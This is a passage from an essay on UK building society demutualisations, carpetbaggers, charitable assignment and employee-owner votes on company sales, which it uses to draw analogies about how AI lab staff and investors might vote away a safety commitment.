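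Bradford & Bingley's members voted 62% in favour of conversion, a result announced at the annual meeting on 26 April 1999. They cast about 1.5 million postal votes, according to CNNfn's *U.K. thrift set for $4B IPO* (1999). No society's members had previously voted for conversion against their board's advice. The chairman, Lindsay Mackinlay, blamed falling interest rates, which he thought had convinced members that mutual ownership was no longer worth supporting.

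*Building society chiefs attack B&B conversion* (Verity, 1999) reported that fewer than 65% of savers had supported the motion, while more than 60% of borrowers had opposed it. Borrowers had the most to lose because mortgage rates would rise, as the society's executives admitted. A formal conversion vote with these figures would have failed among borrowers and among savers, whose support had to reach 75%.

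In *B&B vows to fight predators as 62% vote for conversion* (Verity, 1999), Bradford & Bingley's chief executive, Christopher Rodrigues, said he was very sad about the result but believed in democracy. Within a month the board had given way and decided to begin a conversion. The heads of five other societies attacked it for abandoning its position without the majority that the law required, and one of them said the payout would be called a bribe in most places. A spokesman for the society replied that the vote had been overwhelming and that critics would have attacked the board whatever it did.

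Dayson suspects that Rodrigues had wanted to convert all along, partly because the society had not adopted the rule that sent new members' windfalls to charity. The £5 million campaign counts against that theory. A simpler explanation is that the directors felt unable to run a mutual after most voters had rejected it. Either way, pressure overrode the society's mission, since no binding vote had yet taken place.

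### When the board changes sides

Bradford & Bingley's members voted again in July 2000, this time on a formal proposal that the board supported. *Should we preach to the non-converted?* (Bien, 2000) reports that 94.5% of voting savers and 89.5% of voting borrowers backed it. Support had risen by about 30 percentage points among savers and about 50 among borrowers in fifteen months, although analysts now forecast a smaller payout than they had in 1999. Their forecasts ranged from £647 to £815, and they doubted that members would get even that.

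The main change was in the board's advice, though that probably doesn't explain the whole shift. Some opponents may have thought the matter settled, or seen little point in staying mutual under managers who no longer supported it. Others may not have voted. But borrowers still expected more expensive mortgages, and nine out of ten of those who voted now accepted them.

Standard Life, a Scottish insurer owned by its policyholders, held a similar pair of votes. In 2000 Fred Woollard, a financier based in Monaco, proposed that it convert, and estimated the average payout at £6,000. The board's campaign against the proposal cost the company £11 million, according to The Independent's *Embattled Standard Life rejects vote on demutualisation*. Woollard needed 75% of the vote. Insurance Journal (2000) reported that he got 45.7% of about 1.1 million votes.

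By 2006 the board had come to support conversion. Share prices had fallen heavily between 2000 and 2003, Standard Life had lost billions on its investments, and the directors had decided they needed to raise money on the stock market. This time 98% of voters supported conversion, by 1,545,314 votes to 32,474 according to the Birmingham Post. The number voting yes had roughly tripled, although the average windfall of about £1,700 was less than a third of what Woollard had promised. The company's circumstances had changed much more than Bradford & Bingley's had, so its members had better reasons to vote differently. The Independent's *Standard Life wins huge backing for £5.5bn float* notes that a flotation in 2000 would have paid members far more, and that the chairman who recommended conversion in 2006 had fought it six years before.

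Members followed their boards even on a motion that carpetbaggers had written. In 2000, campaigners at the Chelsea and Skipton building societies proposed a motion asking the boards to "consider" a change of status. Both boards recommended a yes vote, saying they considered the question all the time. The motion won 88% of the vote at the Chelsea and 90% at the Skipton, and the boards soon announced that they had considered a change and that the societies would stay mutual.

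A recommendation could also win a large majority when no flotation was planned. In 2009 the Britannia Building Society merged with the Co-operative Group's financial business, which kept it from being owned by outside shareholders. The Birmingham Post reported that 88.6% of savers who voted supported the merger, close to the share that had backed Abbey's conversion twenty years earlier.

Leek United, a small local society, was one of two exceptions to this pattern. In 1999 an outside company offered £30.5 million for the business, or about £500 for each of its 60,000 members. The board, local MPs and one of the two local newspapers opposed the bid, and 650 people marched in support of the society. Only 26.7% of voters wanted to accept. Members with strong local ties to their society may resist a payout more than members of a national one, though £500 was also less than most carpetbaggers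 promised.

The other exception is the insurer Liverpool Victoria (LV=), whose board recommended a sale but lost the vote. In December 2021 it asked members to approve a sale to Bain Capital, an American private equity firm, for £530 million. Members were to receive £100 each, worth much less than Abbey's £130 had been in 1989. About 69% of those voting said yes, short of the 75% required, and only about 15% of members voted. The recommended conversions in the table had all cleared that threshold easily. The small payment probably contributed to the defeat, and the choice of buyer presumably did too, since politicians and commentators had spent months attacking the sale of a 178-year-old mutual to private equity.

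### How much the money explains

Money clearly influenced the members. Nobody would have campaigned to turn Nationwide into a bank if its members had stood to gain nothing, and when boards advised against taking the money, 49% of voters at Nationwide, 62% at Bradford & Bingley and 46% at Standard Life wanted it anyway. These are the most useful figures for judging how ready people are to override a mission, because members who voted yes at the Halifax did so after their board had told them the society would be better off as a bank. The difference between savers and borrowers in 1999 also suggests that money mattered. Both groups heard the same campaign, but the group with more to lose was about 25 percentage points less willing to convert.

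A larger sum did not reliably bring more votes. Standard Life's members rejected a promised £6,000, while Bradford & Bingley's accepted between £1,000 and £2,000. There were too few contested votes, in organizations too different from one another, to show that the size of the payout doesn't matter. The payout on its own seems to have persuaded about half the voters, and no campaign of this kind reached the 75% that a conversion needed.

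The board's support usually brought in the remaining votes a conversion needed. Comparing recommended votes with contested ones probably exaggerates the effect of that support, because boards proposed conversions when they expected to win, and there may have been better arguments for those conversions. The two votes at Bradford & Bingley avoid much of this problem, and support still rose by 30 points or more between them.

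These results are roughly what the theory of pivotal votes would predict, since no single member came near to deciding the outcome even at Nationwide, where the vote was closest. But a member who thought her vote would be decisive might also have trusted the board, so the results don't prove that people voted carelessly.

Staff at an AI lab understand its products far better than savers understood banking, so they may defer less to their leaders. Even so, a proposal to drop a safety rule would be much more dangerous if the founders told staff the rule was obsolete than if an outside investor offered staff money to abolish it.

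### Greed or management?

Many defenders of mutual ownership blamed the members. In a 1999 parliamentary motion, *Bradford And Bingley Building Society (No. 2)*, the MP Andrew Love regretted that they had chosen a short-term windfall over the long-term benefits of a mutual, and blamed relatively new members in particular. Hardern also attributed the votes to the windfall, but without disapproval. He told The Independent that majorities of 97% were no mystery when free shares billed as worth £1,000 turned out to be worth nearly £2,000.

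Cook and colleagues put more of the responsibility on managers. Until 1999 every conversion had the board's support, and managers were the main instigators. Some stood to gain a lot. When Lloyds bought the Cheltenham & Gloucester, the society's chief executive was in line for share options worth four years' basic pay, and he and his close family were due cash bonuses of £37,600. The chairman's family was due £55,000. Campaigners for mutual ownership later pointed to a Bradford & Bingley director whose pay rose from £87,698 in 1999 to £221,530 in 2000.

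Some of the official reasons for converting also look weak. Several boards, including those of the Halifax and the Woolwich, said that they needed to raise capital from shareholders. But Cook and colleagues cite a 1999 analysts' report which found that the converting societies had been better capitalized than those that stayed mutual, and that all of them had then aimed to reduce their capital ratios. They had little obvious need for more capital. Conversion did give them more freedom to enter other businesses, which some managers may sincerely have thought essential.

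Managers' self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because Nationwide's directors fought conversion for years even though they could have expected similar rewards. Members also put pressure on boards before any vote. Dayson reports that the management of the Leeds Permanent, which merged with the Halifax in 1995, thought its members would expect a payout like the one at the Cheltenham & Gloucester. This was one reason the two societies agreed to convert after merging. Another was that free shares would make branch closures easier to accept. A senior Halifax manager had said earlier that only the prospect of releasing value would persuade members, since they would find the other arguments arcane.

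The view that managers drove the conversions fits the cases up to 1998 better, and the view that members were greedy fits Bradford & Bingley in 1999. In the earlier cases the directors chose the timing, wrote the case for change and controlled what members read, and the windfall made their proposal easy to accept. It seems harsh to call those voters greedy, because many had little idea that they owned anything until the board offered to pay them for it. At Bradford & Bingley, members knew that their directors opposed conversion, and most of those voting still chose the payout.

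### What became of the converted societies

None of the ten survives as an independent bank. Larger banks bought several of them. Barclays took over the Woolwich in 2000 and announced in 2015 that it would phase out the name, according to the Building Societies Association's *List of demutualised building societies*. The Spanish bank Santander bought Abbey National in 2004 and the Alliance & Leicester in 2008. Others lost their independence in the financial crisis. The government nationalized Northern Rock in February 2008 and Bradford & Bingley's mortgage business that September. Lloyds and the taxpayer had to rescue the Halifax, which had merged with the Bank of Scotland. Gosling's *MPs first draft of banking crisis history* counts three of the four banks that the government saved from collapse as casualties of demutualization.

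The members' votes to convert were not necessarily foolish, because they could sell their windfall shares, and many sold early. About a quarter of the Woolwich's new shareholders sold immediately. A Northern Rock member could have sold 500 free shares for £2,315 in 1997, ten years before the bank ran into trouble. Abbey's 130p shares had reached £12.21 by July 1999. People who held on until 2008 could lose nearly everything, but voting to convert had not obliged them to keep their shares.

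No one can say how the societies that converted and later failed would have fared as mutuals. Their managers took the fatal risks years after the votes, and a voter in 1997 could hardly have foreseen them. Remaining a mutual did not guarantee safety either. The Dunfermline Building Society, whose chief executive had joined the attack on Bradford & Bingley's board in 1999, was still a mutual when it failed in March 2009.

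Mortgage rates are a better guide to what members gave up, because the cost was visible at the time. In July 2000 Bien found the Halifax charged 7.74% and Northern Rock 7.79%, while Nationwide charged 7.29%. On a £50,000 loan the difference was £225 to £250 a year. Savers didn't lose out in the same way, since some of the converted banks paid them more than the surviving societies did.

Conversion was usually a good deal for savers who sold their shares promptly. Borrowers with many years left on their mortgages and later customers who had never had a vote paid for part of that gain. When the banks failed, taxpayers bore much of the risk, including people who had never belonged to a building society.

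## Carpetbagging and the rule that gave new members' windfalls to charity

Some of the people who voted in these ballots had joined a society only because it looked likely to hold one. These carpetbaggers opened an account at each society that might convert, using the smallest deposit that carried membership, often £100. Each account gave them a vote and a claim on any windfall, which Dayson puts at between £800 and £2,500. They then waited for the board to propose a conversion, or signed a motion calling for one. Their money earned interest and they could withdraw it afterwards, so they risked little. The Independent reported in 1996 that as the largest societies announced plans to convert, speculators moved on to the smaller ones that had taken their places in the top ten.

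The word "carpetbagger" came from the American South, where it meant northerners who arrived after the Civil War to profit from the region's defeat. It caught on in Britain in 1996, when the Woolwich set a cut-off date in the past, which deprived 35,000 recent savers of a windfall. Asked why, the society's Peter Robinson said he had no conscience about refusing votes to carpetbaggers. Some of them later named their website after the insult. Its operator told Dayson that 10,000 to 15,000 people visited each month, though only about thirty wrote there regularly. Users swapped tips on which societies still accepted newcomers, and they used pseudonyms because societies expelled carpetbaggers they could identify.

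### How many people joined

Birmingham Midshires, a society often named in the press as a likely takeover target, opened more than 140,000 savings accounts for speculators in the first months of 1996, four times as many as a year earlier, according to The Independent's *Midshires acts to foil 'carpetbaggers'*. By the summer of 1997 it had opened another 300,000. It had raised its minimum deposit three times in fifteen months, to £2,500, but told The Independent that this still didn't deter people.

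Nationwide opened 25,000 accounts in one day in June 1997, about as many as it normally opened in a week, and some branches ran out of passbooks (The Independent's *Nationwide fends off speculators*). It soon closed to new savers. Britannia shut its instant access account to newcomers after queues formed at every branch. Building societies together took in £1.84 billion that month, more than twice as much as in May. Some of that money came from savers seeking better interest rates than the newly converted banks offered, rather than from carpetbaggers.

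Building societies tried to keep speculators out. The Alliance & Leicester raised the minimum for its investment accounts to £5,000, and the Derbyshire refused savers from outside the wider Midlands. National Counties sent people's cheques back. The Newcastle closed some accounts that carried membership and offered deposit accounts instead. But these measures also turned away children and other small savers, whom the societies existed to serve.

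### Hardern, Major and Muir

Michael Hardern founded his group, Members for Conversion, in 1996. Tes, a magazine for teachers, reported that the group had 10,000 members and that 35 societies had expelled him. When he and four allies stood for Nationwide's board in July 1997, the press expected them to win, but they lost by almost three to one. Just before the result, The Independent had explained that a high turnout would help them, because savers had the most to gain from a windfall.

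A commentary in the same newspaper, *At last, a building society that puts up a fight*, gave Nationwide's board much of the credit. Members of other societies had heard only the case for converting, and Nationwide's directors were the first to argue openly for staying mutual. Cicutti (1998), in *The fight to keep the Nationwide mutual is on again*, supported the board but complained that it had colour-coded the ballot papers to steer members towards the "right" vote.

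Hardern stood for Nationwide's board again in 1998, alongside Andrew Muir. Both lost, and the conversion motion on the same ballot narrowly failed. Nationwide could then refuse any similar motion until 2001. In December 1998, Hardern's group turned to seven other societies. All seven refused its conversion motion, relying on a 1974 court case that allowed a society to reject motions interfering with its management. Britannia let Hardern stand for its board, but he withdrew a few days before voting closed, leaving the society with a £3 million bill. It expelled him and 300 supporters.

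Stephen Major was the plumber whose motion won at Bradford & Bingley in 1999. He told Berwick (1999), in *Building society triumphs over carpetbaggers*, that the society had more carpetbaggers than any other, and that a campaign that failed there had little chance elsewhere. Dayson writes that the society had neither raised its minimum deposit nor made new members give up their windfalls, but The Independent counted it among the societies that had shut speculators out. Both accounts could be true if the society shut speculators out after most of them had already joined.

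Muir carried on at Nationwide after Hardern left. In 2001 he won just under 470,000 votes for a board seat, about half his 1998 total, and the carpetbaggers' website announced that it would submit no more conversion motions. According to *More On Nationwide* (2002), Muir's 2002 resolution had 300 more signatures than it needed, but the society rejected it as an attempt to direct the board. In that year's board election he finished behind Tim Tanner, a member who wanted Nationwide to stay mutual and become more democratic.

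### New voters or changed minds?

Support for a conversion could grow because speculators joined or because existing members changed their minds. The societies didn't publish results by length of membership, so the totals are only a rough guide to which happened.

Speculators should have mattered most at Birmingham Midshires, where savers approved the sale to the Halifax by 525,000 votes to 25,000. Even if all 300,000 people who joined in early 1997 stayed and voted yes, they didn't create the majority, because the other savers would have approved the sale by 225,000 to 25,000, or 90% in favour. The newcomers may have helped meet another legal requirement, that half of all eligible savers support a sale to an existing company. The 73% turnout implies about 750,000 eligible savers. Removing the speculators leaves 225,000 votes in favour out of about 450,000 eligible savers, almost exactly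 the legal minimum. The real effect was probably smaller, because some speculators will have left or failed to vote.

The evidence from Bradford & Bingley suggests that members changed their minds between the two ballots. The society had closed to new savers before the first ballot, so newcomers can hardly account for the jump in support at the second.

Nationwide's board elections are harder to interpret. The candidates' votes for 1998 in the table are estimates from the 60–40 result.

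| Election | Eligible | Voted | For pro-conversion candidates | For the board's candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.5 million | 1.3 million | About 350,000 each | About 950,000 each |
| 1998 | About 5.2 million | 2.2 million | About 900,000 | About 1.3 million |
| 2001 | 6 million | 1.8 million | Just under 470,000 (Muir) | 1.2 to 1.3 million each |

The pro-conversion vote grew by about 550,000 in the first year. Some of that must have come from people who had rushed to join in the spring of 1997. But even at 25,000 new accounts a day, newcomers could account for the whole increase only if the rush lasted 22 days and all of them voted for the rebels. A new Act had also given all depositors equal membership rights, so the electorate probably gained many long-standing customers. And the conversion motion may have drawn votes from members who had not voted in the previous year's election.

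Between 1998 and 2001 the number of people voting fell by roughly 400,000, and Muir's vote fell by about the same number, while the board's vote hardly changed. His supporters seem to have lost interest rather than changed sides. By 2001 they had less to vote for, with no conversion motion on the ballot and a smaller likely windfall, which The Independent's *Davis to leave Nationwide at year end* put at upwards of £500, compared with about £2,000 in 1998.

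Dayson's survey of 100 building society members offers some direct evidence, though the sample is small. Among those who had received shares from an earlier conversion, 40% wanted their own society to become a bank, compared with 25% of the others. Opposition to demutualization was strongest among people who had belonged to their mutual for more than twenty years. So newcomers who had already received a windfall probably did bring different views. But seven members who had received one elsewhere now opposed conversions because the service had deteriorated afterwards.

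### What new members signed

In October 1997 Nationwide announced that new members would have to give any future windfall to charity. *Carpetbaggers must give windfalls to charity* (Verity, 1997) reported that the society hoped to drop the high minimum deposits that were putting off ordinary savers. The rule, known as charitable assignment, took effect on 3 November. It exempted anyone who was already a member on 2 November, as long as their membership continued without a break.

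Nationwide's published terms require everyone who opens an account to apply to join its charity, the Nationwide Foundation, as a "charity member". The applicant agrees that if the society ever transfers its whole business to a company, the foundation will receive any benefit she would otherwise have received. The agreement covers both flotations and takeovers, and it continues after a merger with another building society. If she closes her account, it still applies to benefits that arise within two years of her leaving. She keeps her savings, which become a deposit with the new company.

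Nationwide also made the promise very hard to undo. Members can't revoke it, and the society and the foundation have both agreed not to release them from it. The foundation can enforce it in its own right. The society may stop requiring the promise from future applicants if it announces the change publicly, but those who have already signed remain bound. A later board that favoured conversion therefore couldn't win over these members by letting them keep their windfalls.

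The member keeps her vote, but the rule reduces her payout, W in the earlier formula, to zero. It doesn't change L, the value of better mortgage and savings rates, so if she cares only about her own money, she should vote against conversion. A generous member might vote for it, because a million assigned windfalls of £500 would give the foundation £500 million.

By October 2001, 51 other societies had adopted such a clause. Cumberland Building Society applied one to savers who joined after 16 November 1998 and made it irrevocable. Newbury Building Society's *Charitable Assignment* describes a weaker version, dating from February 2000, which covers only the first five years of membership. That would deter people hoping for a quick profit but not patient speculators, and the regulars on the carpetbaggers' website thought of themselves as patient. Nationwide's chairman had wanted new members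 to wait before they could vote or qualify for shares, and press commentary suggested two to five years, but members could still seek a windfall once the wait was over.

### Did the rule stop conversions?

Charitable assignment seems to have achieved its immediate aim of deterring carpetbaggers. Nationwide reduced its minimum deposit to £1 and accepted new savers again, which would have been hard to do if such a small deposit still gave them a claim on a windfall. In November 1999, carpetbaggers organizing motions through their website chose the Portman, the Chelsea and the Skipton because none of the three had a charity clause. The rule thus protected the societies that adopted it partly by diverting speculators to those that had not.

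The case that the rule ended conversions altogether is weaker, because in April 1999 it covered only one million of Nationwide's eight million members. Everyone who had joined earlier, including the speculators who had caused the trouble, could still keep any windfall. The number of exempt members falls as they die or close their accounts, and they may also assign their rights voluntarily. But in the first few years, most of the electorate still stood to gain a windfall from conversion.

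Even so, the rule may have decided the 1998 ballot. If people joined at a steady rate, nearly half a million had signed the clause by that July. If they had voted at the general turnout of 43% and split 60–40 against conversion, they would have given the board a lead of about 42,000 votes, more than its winning margin of 33,700. Nobody knows how they voted, and some may have joined too late to take part.

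Legal changes helped the boards too. From December 1999 the government required 500 signatures instead of 50 for a members' motion at the larger societies. Major thought this would be nearly impossible, but the website had just collected more than 500 for its motion at the Portman. The Portman dismissed the motion as invalid anyway and expelled the people who had signed it. The Yorkshire went further than the law and changed its own rules so that a members' motion had to meet the same thresholds as a formal conversion, which Major's 62% would not have met.

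Cicutti (1999) argued in *If societies are to fight carpetbaggers they must focus on their USP* that no such device would work. He thought that a board that ignored a majority would enrage its members, and that only better rates could keep them loyal. He was right about Bradford & Bingley, whose board gave way at once. But the Portman's board defied its carpetbaggers and survived the angry annual meeting that followed. Better rates were also expensive. The Independent reported that Nationwide's pre-tax profit fell by 33%, to £264.8 million, as it narrowed its margins.

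By 1999 Nationwide was the only remaining society large enough to survive as an independent bank, and the others offered a bidder little extra business for the price. Most boards that wanted to convert had already done so, and the remaining boards could veto a conversion. Board resistance and smaller payouts are probably the main reasons conversions stopped after Bradford & Bingley's vote in 2000. Charitable assignment ended the rush to open speculative accounts. It also made a revival less likely, because each year it added voters who had nothing to gain from one.

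### When a lab's electorate changes

A lab that hires quickly can lose its majority for safety even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 70% of the original staff would vote to keep a costly safety rule, but only 40% of later recruits would. If the staff doubles, support falls to 55%. If it triples, support falls to 50%, which is no longer a majority. Recruits may instead care more about safety than the original staff, in which case growth would strengthen support for the rule.

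Share sales change a lab's owners in a different way. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had cashed out $14 billion. The buyers may care only about their return. Later buyers also need more growth to make a profit, because they gain nothing from growth that came before they bought. In September 2026, OpenAI was in early talks about a private funding round that could value it at $1.2 trillion or more, according to The Information's *OpenAI's Next Round*.

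Buying a few shares after a stock market listing is the closest equivalent to opening a £100 account, because anyone can do it. At Anthropic such buyers have little say. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to take over once enough of them have left. The departure of a few founders could therefore change who controls Anthropic more than an influx of small shareholders would.

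The comparison with carpetbagging fails in an important respect, because a lab can exert more control over its electorate than Birmingham Midshires could. A saver needed only a deposit, and could belong to thirty societies at once without doing anything for any of them. An employee has to pass interviews, where the lab can ask what she thinks about safety, then work full time and usually wait years for all her shares to vest. But a lab competing for scarce engineers may not be choosy, and an applicant who wants the job for the equity can feign commitment to the mission.

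Charitable assignment would also be difficult to copy. A conversion produced a separate payment that a society could redirect to charity, but the gain from dropping a safety rule would be mixed with other influences on the share price. A lab would have to assign some of the equity itself to charity, much as Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away most of theirs. If the rule applied only to new recruits, it would exempt existing employees, as Nationwide's exempted existing members. The exemption would matter more at a lab because the earliest employees usually hold the most valuable shares, whereas Nationwide's existing members stood to gain no more than new ones would have without the rule.

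## How employee-owners voted on selling their companies

Employees who own their company have more at risk in a sale than savers had in a building society's conversion. A bad sale can cost employees their jobs, whereas a saver who disliked a conversion could move her money elsewhere. Employees also know the business from the inside. In both ways they are more like an AI lab's staff than savers are, and several groups of them have had to choose between a large payout and what their company stood for.

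### New Belgium Brewing

New Belgium, the Colorado brewer of Fat Tire beer, was the fourth-largest craft brewery in the United States. From 2012 its staff owned all of it through an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a trust that holds company shares in individual retirement accounts. In November 2019 a subsidiary of the Japanese brewer Kirin agreed to buy it. The reported price was $350 million to $400 million, and the deal needed the employees' approval (Brewbound, *New Belgium Employee Owners Vote in Favor of Sale*, 2019).

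The company had told staff that more than 300 of them would each gain over $100,000 in retirement money, according to BizWest (2019). Just before the vote, a human rights group urged them to refuse because of Kirin's connections to Myanmar's military and the persecution of minorities there. They approved the sale anyway. The Colorado Sun (2019) reported that the company would not reveal how many voted or how the vote split, so outsiders can't tell whether the appeal changed any minds.

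Kim Jordan, a co-founder, gave a less mercenary reason for selling. She said the brewery needed to expand but also had to find cash for the ESOP and for shareholders who wanted to sell. Employee-owned companies often face this strain because they usually have to buy back the shares of people who leave, which costs more as the shares rise in value.

### The British bus companies

When the British government privatized local bus services in the late 1980s and early 1990s, staff bought many of the companies, often with their unions' help. *The Rise and Fall of Employee-Owned UK Bus Companies* (Spear, 1999) cites a count of 22 companies with substantial employee ownership in 1993, about 30% of the sector. By 1997 only three or four were still independent, and one of those was considering a bid.

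The drivers of GM Buses South in Manchester each borrowed £1,000 to buy shares in 1994. Two years later Stagecoach, a fast-growing bus group, offered them ten times as much for the shares. Pensioners who expected higher fares and fewer buses protested outside the drivers' meeting with placards reading "Our need, their greed" (Tooher, 1996, *Pensioners lead protest at pounds 41m Stagecoach takeover*). In a 20-minute meeting, the drivers voted overwhelmingly to sell. One of them compared the sale to a lottery win and said most of his colleagues had never seen £10,000.

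At Strathclyde Buses in Glasgow, a £300 stake bought in 1993 was worth £35,000 when FirstBus made its offer in 1996. FirstBus admitted that fares would probably rise, though not by much more than inflation. Tooher (1996), in *Takeover nets bus workers pounds 35,000*, reports that the union planned to recommend the deal to its members, who held almost two-thirds of the company. About 1,400 other employees hadn't bought shares at privatization, so they got nothing and had no say in the takeover, though their opinion of it would make a useful comparison.

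Besides the money, employees had reason to sell because they could lose both their jobs and their savings if their company stayed independent and lost to a competitor. Rival companies were fighting "bus wars" on the same routes, and in Darlington one operator carried passengers free. Spear points out that employee-owned companies found it hard to raise capital without letting in outside shareholders, and that competition law discouraged neighbouring ones from merging.

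Preston Bus is the clearest case of a sale under duress. Its workforce still owned all of it in 1997, and it wasn't sold until 2009. TransportXtra's *Stagecoach completes Preston Bus buy* (2009) reports that the employee shareholders approved the sale that January. The price was £6 million, or about £20,000 for each of the 300 or so employees if they held equal stakes. TransportXtra's *Stagecoach set to sell Preston Bus* (2011) reports that a long bus war had badly weakened the company before the sale, and that it felt it had no choice.

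Mainline, in South Yorkshire, received a much more generous offer in 1998. FirstGroup (formerly FirstBus) bid £6.40 a share, nearly three times the auditors' March valuation. *Penny stocks pay off for Mainline* (Verity, 1998) gives the example of a 64-year-old coach painter who stood to receive £32,000, for shares that had originally cost a penny each, if his colleagues voted yes.

Harrison, whom Strathclyde's employee shareholders had nominated to its board, wrote in The Herald that employee ownership ended in Scotland's bus industry because the windfalls were so large and because most workers had never been attached to the idea. They and their unions would have preferred the buses to stay publicly owned, and bought the companies only because the government was going to sell them to someone. A lab employee who joined because of a safety mission starts with a stronger commitment than those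 bus workers had.

In the Manchester deal, the sellers protected their own interests. Stagecoach promised to recognize the union, keep the pension arrangements and make no compulsory redundancies for at least three years. It made the drivers no comparable promise about fares. In the earlier formula, the buyer reduced L, the sellers' own losses, but left H, the harm to other people, about the same, and that was enough to win the vote. Passengers depended on the service but had no votes and nothing to bargain with.

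### Leaving Mondragon

Mondragon is a network of worker cooperatives in Spain's Basque region, which are owned by their workers, who normally have one vote each and share the profits. On 16 December 2022 the members of two of its largest cooperatives, the lift maker Orona and the industrial group Ulma, voted to leave. The two together accounted for about 15% of the network's sales. Support for leaving was 72% in Orona and 80% in Ulma according to Naiz's *Ulma y Orona abandonan la Corporación Mondragon* (2022), or 70% and 81% according to NCEO's *Two Coops Leave the Mondragon Corporation*.

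Two industrial co-ops left the Mondragon group, and their workers still own them. But by leaving, the members ended a costly commitment to support other cooperatives. Co-op News' *New trouble for Mondragon as two industrial co-ops leave the fold* explains that each had paid 10% of its profits into a common fund for struggling cooperatives. Both were very profitable, so they could expect to pay in more than they took out.

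They said they wanted autonomy from the network's management, and there had been friction over this for some time. *El desarrollo territorial del movimiento cooperativo vasco* describes the departures as a sign that cooperative identity had been eroding. The two explanations are compatible, since members who feel less attached to a network will resent its managers more. The vote can't show how much the 10% mattered, because members had to accept or reject the whole package.

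The boards of both companies had proposed leaving, but support was lower than the 90% or more that British building societies usually got when their boards recommended a windfall. Two votes are too few to prove anything, but members plausibly followed their leaders more readily when the reward was immediate cash.

### John Lewis, where nobody could sell

The John Lewis Partnership, which runs British department stores and the Waitrose supermarkets, calls its employees "partners" and gives them a share of the profits, but none of them owns shares they could sell. John Spedan Lewis, the founder's son, gave the business away in two stages, in 1929 and 1950. John Lewis Partnership's *75 Years of the Partnership’s Second Trust Settlement* (2025) explains that ultimate control passed to a trust company, whose trustees include the chairman, deputy chairman and three staff members.

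In May 1998 a newspaper item calculated that a stock market flotation would bring each partner about £100,000, by dividing an estimated value of around £4 billion by 40,000 employees. Barker (1999), in *Not knowingly undersold*, cites a more careful estimate of perhaps £30,000, which was still far more than most building society members received. The staff magazine filled with angry letters from both supporters and opponents of a flotation.

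The chairman, Sir Stuart Hampson, replied that partners could not cash in the business "at the whim of one generation". The Independent's *John Lewis is not up for sale, says chairman* reported his view that only an Act of Parliament could change the trust. Barker thought a High Court ruling might also change it, but considered both routes very unlikely to succeed. The trust company had to act for future staff as well as present ones, so even a unanimous referendum could not have forced a sale. In September 1999 the partnership's central council, most of whose members were elected, refused to hold a referendum and condemned the idea as "collective greed".

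How many partners wanted to sell is unclear. *John Lewis suffers third fall in profits* (Cope, 1999) reports that the magazine had received 62 letters in favour of a sale and about 71 against. Hampson stressed that 62 was a small number in a workforce of nearly 40,000, but so is 71. A month earlier, The Independent had judged from the published letters that a majority wanted the money. Some employees also accused management of refusing to print letters that asked for a referendum. John Lewis is therefore good evidence that a trust can stop a sale, but weak evidence that employee-owners will turn down a windfall.

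Barker wrote that the trust would expire 21 years after the death of the last descendant of King Edward VII who had been alive in 1929. That was Queen Elizabeth II, who died in September 2022. If the clause still applies as Barker described it, the trust will end in 2043, and the staff may then face the question of whether to sell the company again.

Management posed a more recent challenge in 2023, when the chair, Sharon White, considered selling a minority stake to outside investors to raise money for the struggling business. The staff council backed White's leadership but criticized the company's results, in votes that ESM describes as symbolic. White told the council that there was "absolutely no question of demutualisation", according to the Jersey Evening Post. Although the trust had removed the staff's incentive to sell, the company still needed capital, and the same need led OpenAI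 and Anthropic to seek outside investors.

### Why refusals are so hard to find

The national press reported New Belgium's sale within hours, but a refused offer usually leaves no public trace because the company has little reason to tell anyone. It is very hard to find a named employee-owned company whose staff voted against an offer, partly because of how American companies handle offers.

*Who decides whether to sell*, from the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), an American research and membership organization, describes how a company with an ESOP handles a purchase offer. The chief executive first decides whether the offer is serious and can ignore it if it isn't. The board then considers whether to pass it on to the ESOP's trustee. If the company would rather stay independent, the trustee typically insists on a price at least 30% to 50% above the latest valuation. The employees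 might vote after that, but the law gives them that right only if the buyer is purchasing the company's assets. If the buyer wants the shares instead, employees vote only if the company has chosen to let them.

Three groups have already approved an offer by the time employees see it. In a 2026 analysis, NCEO found that employees almost always vote yes when the trustee recommends an offer.

Looking only at staff votes can overstate how often employee-owned companies are sold, because it leaves out offers rejected before a vote. Suppose that buyers approach 200 of 1,000 employee-owned companies over several years. Chief executives, boards and trustees reject 180 of the approaches, and staff vote on the other 20 and accept 19. Staff then accept 95% of the offers they vote on, but only 9.5% of the companies approached are sold, or 1.9% of all 1,000.

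Leaders often turn buyers away before the staff see the offers, so it is also unclear what the staff would have done. Building society members could force a vote against their board's wishes, as they did at Nationwide and Bradford & Bingley, but American employee-owners have no comparable history of contested votes.

The law also doesn't let a trustee put the company's mission first. NCEO explains that the trustee must judge an offer by employees' interests as members of a retirement plan and disregard their interests as workers. If staff vote against selling, the trustee should normally defer to them, but can override the vote if refusing a high offer would breach pension law (NCEO 2017).

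### How often employee ownership ends in a sale

Counts of all ESOPs are a better guide than a list of cases because they include the ones that never make the news. NCEO (2026) found 6,411 American companies with an ESOP in 2023. For an earlier project, it collected records on more than 3,300 companies from the firms that administer their plans. NCEO's *Repurchase Not Major Driver of ESOP Plan Termination* reports that about 2% of the companies ended their plan each year, slightly over half of them because they had accepted an attractive offer. On those figures, about 1% of ESOP companies sell in a typical year, and about a sixth sell within 20 years.

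That figure is probably too low because, as NCEO's *Why are ESOPs Terminated?* acknowledges, companies using these large administrators may get better advice than others or already be more committed to employee ownership. NCEO's *Why Has the Total Number of ESOPs Gone Down* says that about 4% of plans end each year, most of them because the company received a great offer. At that rate, more than half of all plans would end within 20 years, and over a quarter of all the companies would be sold.

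A third set of figures supports the higher of the two rates. According to NCEO's *New Data on ESOP Persistence over Time* (2007), about 40% of the ESOPs set up in the 1980s still existed. Those plans were then about 22 years old on average. If 2% had ended each year, 64% would have survived, compared with 41% at a rate of 4%.

Price matters a great deal when companies do sell. NCEO also interviewed 30 companies that had ended their plans, 17 of them because another company acquired them. PLANSPONSOR's *NCEO Finds Acquisition a Leading Factor for ESOP Terminations* reports that 12 of those 17 pointed to the terms of the offer, and 8 of the 12 named price as the most important term.

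Most of the 22 British bus companies lost their independence within four years, while a typical ESOP company has perhaps a 2% or 3% chance of being sold in any one year. Evidently, employees and their trustees don't always sell at the first opportunity just because the employees' shares would pay out. But even a small annual risk adds up over the decades that a lab's safety mission would have to survive.

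### Do worker cooperatives turn into ordinary firms?

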